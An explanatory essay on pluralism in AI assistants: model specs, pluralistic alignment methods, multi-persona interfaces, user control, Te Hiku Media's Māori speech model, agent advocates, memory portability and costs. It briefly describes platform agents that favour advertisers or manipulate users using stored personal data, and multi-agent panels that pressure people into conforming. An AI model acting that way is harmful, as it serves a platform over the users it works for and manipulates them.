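An assistant can keep the chat format but present several viewpoints instead of one. If it shows a tenant the cases for suing, settling and dropping the matter side by side, the tenant may be less likely to mistake one model's tendencies for a consensus. A multi-persona interface changes what appears on the screen, whereas work on pluralistic alignment changes the model itself so that its output reflects a range of human values instead of one average.

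### One document for everyone

Anthropic trains Claude on its constitution, and OpenAI sets out in its Model Spec how its models should behave. Ghosh, Kashif and colleagues object that a small group inside one company writes each document, and that the company applies its values to every user, whatever their culture. They still welcome the documents' publication, because it lets outsiders compare a model's behaviour with the stated values.

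In the January 2026 constitution, Anthropic asks Claude to give balanced information on contested political and moral questions and, by default, not to volunteer its own opinion. Claude should also be able to make the strongest case for a view in terms its supporters would accept. It should avoid false balance and speak plainly where the evidence is clear. Businesses that build on Claude can change many defaults, for example by giving the assistant another name and personality. Users can make further changes within the limits that the business and Anthropic set. Anthropic concedes that training is difficult and that Claude's behaviour may not always match the document.

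OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec in October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* lists five underlying values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work. New guidance covers how the model should use past conversations and memories to work out what someone wants. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI also dropped most of its rules on style.

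Under an earlier version of OpenAI's Model Spec, the model was meant to be objective by default on contested questions but to explore any perspective on request. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* described this as part of a commitment to intellectual freedom. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new texts and found them "philosophically and practically similar".

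Neither company, then, gives its model official opinions to repeat, but each applies the same rules to all its users. These rules cover which questions count as contested, which views deserve a fair hearing and how far anyone may change the assistant. People with different values can disagree about the rules as much as about the contested questions.

The people who rate answers during training also shape a chatbot's character. Ghosh, Kashif and colleagues cite figures showing that, of the people who labelled training data for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, 53% were Southeast Asian, 89% had a university education and 47% were between 25 and 34.

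### Three kinds of pluralism

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three things a pluralistic model might do. Under *Overton pluralism*, it presents the whole range of reasonable answers. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of political ideas the public considers acceptable at a given time. Under *steerable pluralism*, the model answers faithfully from a chosen outlook, such as a school of ethics. Under *distributional pluralism*, it gives each answer as often as people in a particular population would.

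*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) illustrates the difference with a hypothetical city deciding whether to expand its car-free streets. Half of the residents want a broad expansion, 30% want an expansion with exemptions and 20% want to keep the present rules.

| Kind of pluralism | A possible answer | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Overton | "Some residents want cars off many more streets, for safety and cleaner air. Others would exempt disabled drivers and deliveries. Others would keep the present rules because they depend on their cars." | Does the reply cover the views that people hold? |
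| Steerable, after the user asks to put access for people with limited mobility first | "Expand, but only with exemptions for disabled drivers and drop-off points close to shops." | Does the answer follow from that priority? |
| Distributional | In 1,000 separate chats, about 500 replies favour a broad expansion, 300 favour exemptions and 200 favour the present rules. | Do the shares match the residents' shares? |

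Distributional pluralism is useful to a researcher who wants to try out a survey before paying to run it. It would work badly for a resident seeking advice, because each chat gives only one opinion, chosen more or less at random. A resident who is still undecided needs to see the range of opinions, while one who knows what matters most to them may prefer an answer steered toward that priority.

Someone also has to decide which answers are reasonable, which outlooks a user may choose and whose opinions the model should match. Sorensen and colleagues point out that a general product like ChatGPT has no obvious target population. They also warn that steering a model towards a broadly defined group can produce a stereotype.

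The choice of population affects whether a model passes the test at all. One measure of the gap between people's answers P and the model's answers Q is

distance = ½ × the sum of |P(y) − Q(y)| over all answers y

Wu and Bodhwani use examples like this one to show that a good match on average can hide large errors about every group. Suppose a city has two districts of equal size, and 80% of people in one and 20% in the other want more car-free streets. A model that swaps the two figures still correctly predicts 50% for the whole city, so the distance between the predicted and actual shares is 0 for the city but 0.6 within each district.

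The distance can also be small when the model leaves out a view entirely. If people divide 70%, 20% and 10% among three answers and the model gives those answers 70%, 30% and 0% of the time, the distance is only 0.1, even though the model never gives the answer that one person in ten would choose.

Sorensen and colleagues present early evidence that standard training on human preferences makes a model's answers match the spread of human opinion less closely. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* suggests that this training mostly removes unhelpful material and produces longer answers, which combine points that the model would previously have spread over several. Some of the variety that seems to have been lost may therefore now appear within individual answers.

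### How many viewpoints an answer covers

In *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (2025), Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues tested how much variety single answers contain. They recruited 1,208 Americans and gave each person three of 60 questions on politics and personal values. Participants wrote their own view, rated how well answers from eight models represented it, and voted on statements by other participants. The researchers used the votes to group people by viewpoint. An answer covered a viewpoint if the people who held it rated the answer at least 4 out of 5 on average.

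The average answer covered 39% of the viewpoints. On gun control, for instance, the researchers found six viewpoints. A reply that reflected only the call for stricter laws and one mixed position would cover two of them, or 33%. But about 66% of participants held one of those two views, so the same reply would score twice as high if coverage were measured by the share of people represented.

The figure rose to 69% when a viewpoint counted as covered if any of the eight models covered it. This supports an interface that shows answers from several vendors, even though models tend to answer alike. However, some of the rise comes from having eight chances to cover each viewpoint, and a user would have to read eight answers to benefit. The models, which include GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are also old now.

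Poole-Dayan and colleagues distinguish pluralism from neutrality. A bland, centrist reply can seem neutral while leaving out most of the views people hold. In their data, raters in another study tended to see the models that covered more viewpoints as more politically slanted, but this evidence is weak because it covers only seven models.

*Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* compared models' answers with people's free-form comments and found that the models covered fewer views once a user had revealed a belief. Memory could make this worse if an assistant treats a user's stored opinion as a request for agreement.

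### A main model and its advisers

Feng, Sorensen and colleagues (2024), in *Modular Pluralism*, tried to widen the range by giving a general model a set of advisers. The system works as follows:

1. The researchers take a small language model and train separate copies of it on texts from different communities. Their standard set has six copies, trained on left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning news and social media.
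2. When a user asks a question, each community model writes a short comment on it.
3. The main model then uses the comments in one of three ways. It summarises them all, selects the one that best fits an outlook the user has named, or answers once for each comment and averages the results.

The three uses correspond to the three kinds of pluralism. To match a population, the system gives each community a weight. Suppose three communities make up 50%, 30% and 20% of the city. After reading each community's comment, the main model gives "expand car-free streets" a probability of 0.8, 0.4 and 0.1. The combined probability is

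0.5 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.54

In tests with one main model, the summaries covered 27.8% more of the relevant values than the strongest alternative did. With another main model, they covered 50.3% more. Simply telling a model to reflect diverse values often produced a stiff "on one hand, on the other" reply. Steering improved less. When asked to answer a survey as a member of an American social group would, ChatGPT picked the group's most common answer 53.1% of the time alone and 56.4% of the time with the advisers.

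Researchers can add a new community to the system without retraining the main model. When they added a model trained on descriptions of African cultures, the gap between the system's answers and survey results from Nigeria and Kenya shrank by 6.7%. A model for Asian cultures reduced the gap for Japan and India by 5.2%. These gains are small, but the system did not get worse for unrelated countries.

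The main model has a lot of control over what users read. On average, the final answer reflected only 51% of the community models' comments, and about a third of its sentences contained material that no community model had supplied. A community's view could therefore be missing from the answer even if the community had its own model in the system.

The choice of advisers also matters. Wu and Bodhwani note that no weighting can include a community that has no model. If three communities have one model each and all models count equally, splitting one community's model into two raises its share from a third to a half, although nobody has changed their mind. *Modular Pluralism* itself warns that a hateful fringe group could train a model and add it.

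Later work has changed the advisers or dropped them. *Pluralistic Alignment for Healthcare* (2025) takes a role-driven approach and compares it with *Modular Pluralism*, among other methods. Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026), in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, trained a single small model to give several perspectives by itself. Training rewarded the model for matching more of the perspectives on a reference list and for not repeating itself. The three-billion-parameter model scored 19.1% higher than the modular system in relative terms. Its average coverage score was 46.7, compared with 27.2 for the same model when the researchers only told it to give several views.

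A single model is cheaper to run than seven, but a high score shows only that it reproduces a largely machine-written list of human views. The list came from a dataset of perspectives that a machine wrote and people then reviewed, and the researchers used language models to add more. Asking whether people feel that an answer represents them, as Poole-Dayan and colleagues do, is a harder test.

### Several personas on the screen

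Ghosh, Kashif and colleagues want to keep different voices separate, rather than combine them into one text as a summary of six communities does. Their mock-up shows a Skeptic, an Optimist, a Fact Checker and a Philosopher answering the same question in parallel. The user can adjust how many personas there are and how much they differ.

The personas may share one memory of the conversation, whereas the agents in a multi-agent system often have separate instructions and tools. A product can run dozens of agents and still present a single viewpoint to the user.

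Ghosh, Kashif and colleagues take many of their ideas from online role-playing games, in which a healer and a fighter see different parts of the same battle. The table lists five of their eight design choices.

| Choice | Options | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Number of voices | From two, for and against, to a large group; role-playing games typically keep three to five active | People can keep only a few voices in mind |
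| Difference between voices | From shades of one view to open opposition | Small differences may reinforce what the user already thinks; voices with nothing in common are hard to compare |
| Display | In turn, side by side, or one main voice with dissent on request | Each option demands a different amount of attention |
| Labels | Colours, roles, ideologies or social groups | The label affects whether the user takes a voice seriously |
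| Who chooses the voices | The user, the system or a community of users | Users may invite only disagreement they find comfortable |

The researchers' main claim is that this one change would reduce three harms, because the single voice lets all three reach the user. People would hand over less of their thinking because they would have to compare the answers. They would see that a political question is open to dispute, so a chatbot's slant would be less likely to narrow their beliefs. Views from outside the dominant culture would also have a place to appear.

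The preprint is a narrative review, with no human participants and no trial of the mock-up. Its conclusion also doesn't follow from its premise, because each harm can reach users in other ways. GPT Tutor, the mathematics program tested in Turkey, had a single voice and still made students do the algebra. If four personas each supplied a finished essay, a student could still copy one.

The claim is weakest on cultural variety. Ghosh, Kashif and colleagues accept that narrow training data and a narrow group of raters also contribute to the loss. If a model has little information about a community, giving a persona that community's name won't add any. They cite a study that compared four models' answers with survey answers from Egypt and the United States and found a Western slant even when the researchers wrote prompts in the culture's main language. In another study, researchers had models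 simulate 277 professional philosophers, and the simulated answers agreed on questions that divide the philosophers themselves.

### When several agents agree

The closest thing to a user test is an experiment in *Multi-Agents are Social Groups* (Song, Tan and colleagues, 2024). Just over 90 people discussed self-driving cars and violent video games with one, three or five AI agents. The agents took the participant's side on one topic and the opposite side on the other. Every group got the same scripted arguments, either from one agent or divided among several, so only the number of agents differed.

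People who faced three agents that disagreed with them moved an average of 0.51 points towards the agents' position on a six-point scale, while people who faced one such agent moved an average of 0.16 points away from its position. Five agents did not shift opinions significantly more than one did. Song and colleagues suspect that five opponents felt so pushy that some people resisted changing their minds.

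When the agents took the participant's side, people with five agents became more extreme in their views than people with three. Neither group differed significantly from people with one agent.

The extra agents didn't make the arguments seem more reliable. Participants reported about the same influence from information in all three groups, but more pressure to conform in the groups with more agents. One participant compared the agents to "a high school clique that I wasn't a part of". The program may have added to this pressure, because a host agent pointed out when the others all agreed. People therefore seem to have understood that five copies of a program don't provide five independent opinions, but some still gave in to the pressure.

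Ghosh, Kashif and colleagues describe the agents as having "distinct stances" and cite the study as support for showing several perspectives. But all the agents in a group argued for the same side, so the study shows what happens when several agents push people toward one position. The preprint acknowledges this danger later, when discussing risks. It also repeats the claim that people with less education were more open to influence from several agents, but in the data, education was linked to feelings of pressure only among people who talked to one agent.

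The experiment was small, and on one topic, self-driving cars, the number of agents made no significant difference to how far people moved towards the agents' view. No participant saw a panel with mixed views, which is what a multi-persona interface is supposed to offer. Still, the experiment gives designers a reason to worry about lopsided panels. If three of four personas recommend settling with the landlord, the tenant may feel outvoted, even if the fourth has the best argument and one model produces all four.

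### Staged disagreement and settled facts

A persona instructed to object will do so even when there is nothing to object to. If the law gives landlords 30 days to return a deposit, the Skeptic has to invent a doubt or drop the role. The tenant can't easily tell whether lawyers disagree on a point or the dispute exists only because a designer wanted four different answers.

Wu and Bodhwani propose measuring both problems:

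coverage = matching views ÷ views that people hold

validity = matching views ÷ views that the system shows

Suppose residents hold four views about car-free streets, and an interface shows six views, three of which match theirs. Its coverage is 75% because it shows three of the residents' four views, but its validity is 50% because nobody holds the other three views it shows. A designer could raise coverage by adding more personas, so validity is needed as a check. Models may not be good at checking validity themselves. *PERSPECTRA* (2026) found that leading models tend to overestimate how many viewpoints a discussion contains and to misread passages in which a writer concedes a point to the other side.

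Showing several views of a settled fact can make the fact look doubtful. Sorensen and colleagues reserve the range of answers for questions without an established correct answer. They define a correct answer as one that people can verify conclusively, or that the overwhelming majority of people across backgrounds accept. An interface therefore has to classify each question before any persona replies. If a single document governs that classification, one company will still decide which questions get several answers, even in a product with ten personas.

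Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating how much support or certainty each view has, although they note that models struggled to do this in 2024. An interface would need to show support and certainty separately. For example, most residents may believe that closing a street will fill neighbouring streets with traffic, but a traffic count could still prove them wrong.

### Effort and the choice of voices

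A single answer is popular partly because it is quick to read. In the study of finance professionals, ChatGPT's replies averaged about 400 words, so four personas writing at that length would produce 1,600 words per question. Ghosh, Kashif and colleagues want people to do some of this extra work, but accept that it may tire them or put them off. They also raise the risk that users will learn to anticipate each persona and discount what it says. A user who has come to expect doubts from the Skeptic could then miss an important one. Nobody yet knows whether this happens, or how quickly.

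A designer could show one main answer and put dissenting views behind a button. That saves effort, but a user who never presses the button sees only one viewpoint. Another design that the preprint describes makes users commit to a position before they see counterarguments from the AI. This resembles the "cognitive forcing" suggested for doctors and has the same weakness, because people may avoid a product that requires this step.

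Whoever chooses the voices has power over the result. A company could pair one eloquent persona with three clumsy opponents, so that the panel looks open but steers everyone to the same conclusion. Ghosh, Kashif and colleagues call this a more sophisticated form of manipulation than a single voice allows. Users who pick their own panel avoid the company's choices but may leave out the critics they find most annoying. The researchers would like communities to develop and share sets of personas, as players do with game characters, but say the users and tools for this don't exist yet.

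They also suggest that an interface could use several value documents, each from a different culture, instead of one constitution. Someone would then have to decide who may write for each culture, and its members are likely to disagree about that and about much of what the document should contain.

### A system for each community

A community could instead have its own assistant, and perhaps own the model behind it. A religious school could use one that answers questions about marriage from its own tradition, without adding answers from three other personas. Members would not have to read views they had already considered and rejected, and the community could correct the assistant when it misstated their beliefs.

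This is close to steerable pluralism, and it raises the same question of whether the system follows the outlook or only imitates its usual answers. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) looks at organisations with their own decision-making policies. In one area, models produced similarly accurate outputs even though they differed widely in how closely their decision process followed the policy. An organisation that checked only the final decisions could therefore adopt a system that worked from values other than its own, and might find out only when an unusual case came up.

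Separate systems also hide disagreement inside a community. Many people belong to several communities, and a young woman in a religious minority may find that neither an assistant for her faith nor one for her age group reflects her views. Dividing communities more finely doesn't easily solve this, because each smaller group supplies fewer survey answers and less text to learn from. Wu and Bodhwani identified 29 studies that met their criteria for testing a kind of pluralism against a defined group of people, but none tested whether a model covers the range of views within a particular country or social group.

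Whether an assistant should present several viewpoints or only one depends on who has to live with the decision. A family planning a funeral can follow its own tradition without persuading anyone else, but a city has to settle on one set of rules for its streets. If residents each consult an assistant that reflects their own views, they may arrive at the council meeting without having heard the other side's reasons.

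*Modular Pluralism* suggests a way to combine the two, since a community could maintain its own model and let a shared assistant consult it. In the tested version, the main model's summary left out about half of the communities' comments. A multi-persona interface could show each comment in full under the community's name, so that residents could read what a neighbouring group's model wrote and members of that group could object if it was wrong.

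## Who controls the tools, and what variety costs

A community that maintains its own model decides far more than one that chooses among a vendor's personas. Most people will never train a model, but they can still have several lesser degrees of control, and specialised tools don't always offer more control than a general chatbot.

### Degrees of user control

The example in the table is a caseworker at a tenants' union who uses an AI research assistant to find and summarise court rulings on deposits. The table is ordered from the least control she could have over the assistant to the most.

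| What she can do | What she gains | What work it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Change settings | Shorter answers, or rulings from her region only | A few minutes in a menu |
| Write standing instructions | Every summary gives the court, the date and the landlord's best argument | Writing the instructions and checking that the assistant follows them |
| Choose the model | She can test two models on old cases and switch if one gets worse | Running the test, and repeating it when new models come out |
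| Hold and move her data and memory | Her notes and case history survive a change of vendor | Exporting, cleaning and storing confidential files |
| Run an open-weight model | No AI vendor can read the files, change the model or withdraw it | Buying hardware, installing updates and securing the machine |
| Decide how to train the model | The union chooses the examples and what counts as an error | Collecting data, paying specialists and testing each version |

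Even if a caseworker can change a tool's settings and instructions, the vendor can still replace the model overnight, and the same instructions may then produce different summaries. People who built custom GPTs also depend on the vendor, because OpenAI will retire the feature on its own timetable. The caseworker has some bargaining power only once she can switch models or take her files to another service.

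Running a model herself depends on its size. A rough rule for the memory it needs is

gigabytes ≈ billions of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

A model with 8 billion parameters, or weights, stored at 4 bits each needs about 4 gigabytes of memory, plus room for the text it is working on, so a decent laptop can run it. A model with 70 billion needs about 35 gigabytes and a much more expensive machine. The strongest open-weight models are several times larger still. To run one of those, the union would probably have to rent a server, and would then depend on a hosting company instead of an AI vendor. The union also wouldn't know which tenancy law the model had learned, because the weights don't reveal the training data.

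A specialised tool can give its user almost no control, and less than a general chatbot does. A tenant using the deposit form can't change its rule or its fields. A doctor using OpenEvidence gets whichever model the company has chosen, and can't easily tell when the model changes. ChatGPT's users can at least write their own instructions.

Ghosh and colleagues argue that people stay in control of a specific tool because they decide when to use it and what to put into it. This gives them control over each use of the tool, but no say in how it works or what happens to their data. More control isn't always better. If every tenant could edit the deposit form's rule, the form would no longer be much of a check on a chatbot's answer.

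### Replaceable parts

Modular design gives users, or the organisations that act for them, a way to change part of a system without training a model. A developer could build the caseworker's assistant from four parts:

1. A search engine takes a question and returns passages from rulings, each with its source.
2. A citation checker takes a ruling and returns any later decision that overturned it.
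3. A language model takes the surviving passages and writes a summary, with a link from each sentence to a passage.
4. A page displays the summary beside the passages and lets her remove any of them.

Because each part has a defined input and output, the union could replace the language model and keep the search engine. It could test the citation checker alone, on 200 rulings whose status its lawyers already know. Ghosh and colleagues add that people should be able to see what data a recommendation used, which alternatives the system considered and how uncertain it was. This is also easier when the parts are separate.

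Separate tools need a common way to connect. If developers link every pair individually, n tools need n(n − 1) ÷ 2 links, so six tools need 15. With a shared standard, each tool needs only one connector. According to New America's *AI Agents and Memory*, the Model Context Protocol increasingly serves as the standard for connecting agents to outside tools.

Connected parts can also compound each other's errors. If each of the four parts works 95% of the time, independently of the others, and any failure spoils the summary, the assistant works only about 81% of the time (0.95⁴). A single large system can fail at the same stages, but its vendor is responsible for all of them. With parts from four suppliers, the union may have to find out which one was at fault.

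A new part can also be worse for the people who depend on it even when it accepts the same input, returns the same kind of output and scores better on the usual test, as happened at a Māori radio station.

### Te Hiku Media

Te Hiku Media is a tribal broadcaster in Kaitāia, in the far north of New Zealand. It builds its own speech recognition for te reo Māori, the Māori language, partly from broadcasts it has archived since 1990. *Solving Failure Modes in the Creation of Trustworthy Language Technologies* (Leoni, Steven and colleagues, 2024) describes how the station's language specialists transcribe and check recordings before engineers use them for training.

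Engineers usually judge speech recognition by its word error rate:

word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + added words) ÷ words in the correct transcript

Over several versions, Te Hiku replaced the model's design and expanded the training data from about 400 hours to 5,000. The error rate fell from 27% to 10%. The model still lost text when a second person began to speak. The next version reduced this problem and lowered the error rate again.

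The language specialists nevertheless refused to release it. Native speakers in the far north often pronounce "wh" as "h", so *whakarongo* (to listen) sounds like "hakarongo", although the spelling stays the same. Earlier versions had handled this correctly, but the new one sometimes dropped the "w" and split the word, turning *whakamua* (forward) into "haka mua", which makes no sense. It also confused two common words, *ko* and *kua*. The specialists were willing to release a version with this confusion, since either word left a grammatical sentence, but not one that failed on their own region's speech.

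The engineers suspected that the 930 hours of English they had added to the training data had taught the model to write every "h" sound as an "h". They added about 90 hours of recordings rich in regional speech and more than 500 hours of artificial examples that switch between the two languages. This fixed the problem and reduced the error rate further.

A vendor that looked only at the error rate would probably have released the faulty version. Te Hiku could refuse because people who knew the dialect had authority over the release, which no setting or standing instruction would have given them. Reviewing each version took two or three language specialists and three or four engineers. The task was narrow enough for the specialists to compare the output with a recording. A community that tried to supervise a general assistant this way would have far more to check.

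The station also controls how others use its work. Its *kaitiakitanga* (guardianship) licence bans using the tools for discrimination or surveillance and lets people who contribute recordings keep ownership of them, according to The Spinoff's *Reclaiming the future*. Telkom University's *Maori text to speech model spurns big tech's values* (2026) gives the model's accuracy as 92% for te reo Māori but 82% for speech that mixes Māori and English.

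Even so, Te Hiku depends on outsiders for some of its technology. Lee reports in *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language* that the model uses a toolkit from the chipmaker Nvidia. A separate university project to build a synthetic Māori voice depends on a year of web hosting and computing power donated by a local company. The project's researcher, Te Taka Keegan, wants three tribes to act as the voice's guardians. They could decide who may use it, but someone will have to pay for the hosting and computing power when the year ends.

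### Agents that work for the user

Few communities could build an agent that shops, answers email and manages accounts. In *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025) focus on whom such an agent works for. A *platform agent* serves the company that controls it, which might be a search engine, a marketplace or an AI company that hopes to become one. An *agent advocate* represents only its user, as a lawyer represents a client, and could run on the user's own hardware or in an encrypted private cloud.

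If the caseworker asks a platform agent to find a removal firm for an evicted tenant, it could favour firms that buy advertising from its owner. She may not notice, since she never sees the full list. An advocate would have no advertisers to favour. Kapoor and colleagues also expect an agent to learn a great deal about its user over the years, which would let a platform manipulate the user more precisely and make the platform harder to leave.

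Kapoor and colleagues think platform agents will win by default, because the big companies already have the users and the data, need a return on the billions they have spent on AI, and can buy up or obstruct smaller rivals. To change this, the researchers propose public support for open models and computing power, and rules that stop platforms from shutting out users' agents. Agents would also carry credentials that identify who is responsible for them, and independent clearinghouses would check their transactions for fraud and collusion.

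The plan is weakest on loyalty. Kapoor and colleagues admit that nobody can yet guarantee that an agent will follow its user's interests, and that a company selling advocates would face the same pressure for profit as any other. They still call advocates an improvement on platform agents in every respect, provided that safety and governance frameworks support them. That condition is important because they also describe a decentralised market of agents as riskier than one policed by a few platforms.

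This proposal doesn't depend on narrow tools. Kapoor and colleagues expect separate agents for email, groceries and investments to merge eventually into one "digital concierge", at least from the user's point of view. Their advocate would be as general as a Dot. A person who cares mainly about control might reasonably prefer one general agent that acts in their interest to ten specialised tools owned by ten platforms.

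### Moving an assistant's memory

An assistant that has stored details of someone's job, family and past questions is more useful than a new one, so people have a reason to stay with it even if a rival is better. Moving this information became easier during 2026. *How to Divorce Your Chatbot* (Tech and Social Cohesion, 2026) reports that most major chatbots let users download their conversations by the end of October. Google and Meta accepted chat files from other services, while Claude accepted a summary of what another assistant had stored. Google's *ICYMI* (2026) explains that, as of 19 November, users could bring chat histories into Gemini as ZIP files and memories as summaries written by the old assistant. *Here's how to switch from ChatGPT to Claude without losing any information* (Shanklin, 2026) describes the move to Claude as simple for people who know where to look.

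A chat history is complete, but the new assistant may have to search thousands of pages. A memory summary is short, but it is the old assistant's interpretation of the user. If that assistant wrongly recorded the caseworker as a landlord, the new one will start with the same mistake unless she corrects the summary first. Neither file reconnects the new assistant to her email or calendar.

European law already gives people some access to this information. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Das and colleagues, 2026) studied ChatGPT's memory using data that 80 users had requested under the EU's data protection law and then donated. But a rival product can't necessarily read data that a researcher can analyse. The Data Transfer Initiative, an organisation that works on data portability, has therefore written a common format for chat exports, described in its *AI & Data Portability*, but the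 format will help only if vendors adopt it. In *A turning point for AI portability* (2026), the organisation welcomed new transfer tools but worried that companies would go back to using people's data to keep them from leaving.

Moving data can also expose it. The new company applies its own terms, including its rules on training, and an export doesn't delete the original. The Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group, released an open-source program called Selective Memory that reduces some of this risk. It reads a ChatGPT or Claude export on the user's own computer, uses keywords and simple patterns to flag potentially sensitive conversations, such as those about health or money, and lets the user remove or redact them before the transfer. For now, users have to install the programming language Python and go through their conversations one at a time. Tech and Social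 Cohesion adds that in a conflict zone, a readable archive on someone's phone could endanger them at a checkpoint.

These transfers all run between general assistants, so they help people replace one with another but not divide their work among several. *The Future of Personal AI*, from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, proposes that users govern a single store of personal context and share parts of it with different tools, depending on the purpose. This would be more useful for dividing work. A legal tool could read the tenant's moving date, for example, but not their medical history.

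### The costs of using many tools

Until people have something like that, they have to update each tool themselves. The caseworker might use a database for rulings, a form for claims, a translator for tenants' letters and a general assistant for everything else. If a tenant corrects their move-out date, the caseworker has to change it in several places. If she misses one, the letter and the claim form will show different dates, and the landlord's lawyer may notice.

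She also pays more. At $20 a month each, the price of a typical ChatGPT subscription, four tools would cost $960 a year, compared with $240 for one. The extra cost may be worth it for the database, if its sources are better, but it is harder to justify for translation, which the general assistant already does.

Using more companies changes the security risk too. Suppose each vendor has a 1% chance of a data breach in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of four has a breach is

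1 − 0.99⁴ ≈ 3.9%

If all four vendors hold the tenant's complete file, splitting the work nearly quadruples the risk of a leak. If each holds only what it needs, a breach is still more likely than with a single agent, but it exposes less. A single agent that can open the user's email, bank account and files could expose all of them in one breach. Real vendors also differ in how well they protect data, and a caseworker has no good way to compare them.

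Comparing the quality of their answers isn't easy either. Two research teams disagreed about OpenEvidence, and a doctor with ten minutes to choose is unlikely to judge it better than they did. The chosen tool may also disappear, since small vendors can close, as Woebot and Yara AI did. Tools that share a model can also share its errors, so a second subscription may provide less of a check than the buyer expects.

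The evidence from 2026 on how people combine assistants is thin, but it suggests they do this when their work gives them a strong reason. Some doctors, such as Adam Rodman, split their questions between OpenEvidence and a general model, whereas nearly all the Belgian students who sought emotional support from chatbots used ChatGPT. Neither example shows what the general public does.

### Why one product tends to win, and why others survive

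These costs partly explain why customers often choose one general product. Companies have reasons of their own to offer one.

A company that serves many professions can spread the cost of developing a general model across them. Suppose the model costs $1 billion to build and another $5 million to adapt to each profession. Serving 100 professions would cost $1.5 billion, or $15 million each, while building a comparable model for lawyers alone would cost just over $1 billion. But a specialised company can rent the general model and pay to develop only the adaptation. Shared costs therefore better explain why there are few large models than why there would be few products.

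Bundling is more of a threat to separate products. Anthropic includes Claude Design in every Claude plan, even the free one, so a company that sells only a design tool has to persuade people to pay for something they may already have. ChatGPT's sections for medical records and bank accounts put similar pressure on health and budgeting apps.

Personal data may give general assistants their most lasting advantage, because each use adds to the data an assistant holds about a person and makes the next use more convenient. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab argues that companies increasingly gain a durable advantage from understanding individuals over time, not only from the size of their networks. The data is also valuable to others. When Google began to let people import memories into Gemini, MediaPost, which writes for the marketing industry, predicted a substantial effect on advertisers (*Google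 Lets Users 'Import Memories' Into Gemini*, 2026).

In *Unbundling AI*, written a year after ChatGPT's release, the technology analyst Benedict Evans explained why separate products might survive alongside general-purpose chatbots. A small business can manage its invoices in Excel with enough nested formulas, but it can also buy QuickBooks, which already has the right buttons. At some point, people want controls so specific to a task that they justify a separate product. Evans expected the same to happen with ChatGPT, and pointed to the hundreds or perhaps thousands of "thin wrappers" that had already appeared, products that add little more than an interface to somebody else's model.

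Evans left open how thin a wrapper could be and still survive. He noted that legal software companies had long used Amazon's and Google's cloud services without worrying that Amazon would start selling to law firms. He wasn't sure the same would be true of language models, and so far it has been only partly true. OpenAI now competes directly for doctors through ChatGPT for Clinicians, but OpenEvidence remains a valuable company.

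Interfaces alone probably won't protect specialised companies for long, because general assistants have started to build interfaces of their own. Specialised products have better prospects if they have something a general vendor can't easily copy, such as a legal database, permission to sell a medical device or a place in a hospital's record system. They can also lock users in through their data as effectively as general products can, as with QuickBooks, whose customers would have to move years of accounts to leave.

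### Do narrow tools use less energy?

Critics of general chatbots also object to the electricity they use, and early measurements supported this objection. In *Power Hungry Processing*, Luccioni, Jernite and Strubell (2024) ran 88 models on ten kinds of task and recorded the energy each used for 1,000 runs. Classifying texts took an average of 0.002 kilowatt-hours, generating text 0.047 and generating images 2.9. General-purpose models also used far more energy than task-specific ones for the same job, even after the researchers allowed for differences in model size.

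Those models were tiny compared with today's. In August 2025, Google reported that the median text prompt in its Gemini apps used 0.24 watt-hours. That is 0.24 kilowatt-hours per 1,000 prompts, or 120 times the 2024 average for classifying a text. But the two figures don't cover the same things. Google's includes idle machines, cooling and other overheads, and it falls to 0.10 watt-hours if only the active AI chips are counted. Google also reported that its energy use per median prompt had fallen by a factor of 33 in a year, so any such ratio goes out of date quickly. A figure for the median text prompt also doesn't show how much energy an agent uses when it works for hours.

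Suppose the tenants' union wants to sort 10,000 old letters by topic. At these rates, a small classifier would use 0.02 kilowatt-hours and a general assistant 2.4, about as much as an electric oven uses in an hour. The difference wouldn't change the union's electricity bill much, but it matters more to a company that sorts a billion messages a day.

Specialised tools save energy by using a small model for a limited task, but many don't do that. A legal assistant that runs on a large general model will use about as much energy as a chatbot, or more if it calls the model several times to search, check and write. Putting the same question to three such products roughly triples the energy use. Cheap tools may also encourage people to process things they would otherwise have left alone, such as those 10,000 letters.

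### Public money and the right to leave

Hospital systems and governments can negotiate with AI vendors in a way that individuals rarely can. Ghosh and colleagues want public buyers to insist on transparency, interpretability and a good fit with existing work. A health service could also demand notice before a vendor changes the model, the right to test each version, and exports in a common format. These terms would give doctors some of the control that they now lack with specialised products. But a long list of conditions might exclude smaller vendors that couldn't afford to meet it. Regulatory costs had a somewhat similar effect when they helped to close Woebot.

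Public computing would help people who want to run or train their own models. Ghosh and colleagues and Kapoor and colleagues want governments to pay for computing power that doesn't depend on a few companies. They have in mind users like the Māori voice project, with its single year of donated hosting. But a community that distrusts its government may not want to keep its recordings on a state-owned server.

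Ghosh and colleagues also want local people to have a say in where companies build data centres and how much water and electricity those centres get. Such pressure can work, as when Google paused a $200 million project in Santiago, Chile, after legal challenges and fears for the city's aquifer. Santiago's residents could not have gained that influence by choosing a different interface or changing their personal settings.

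Portability rules would make it easier to leave a vendor. Kapoor and colleagues suggest applying existing data portability law to agents from the start, before people have years of history with one. Selective Memory shows that a good rule might also let users choose what to move and remove the rest. But portable data is of limited use if the new assistant can't access the apps its user messages people on. The EU is now dealing with this problem in a case about WhatsApp.

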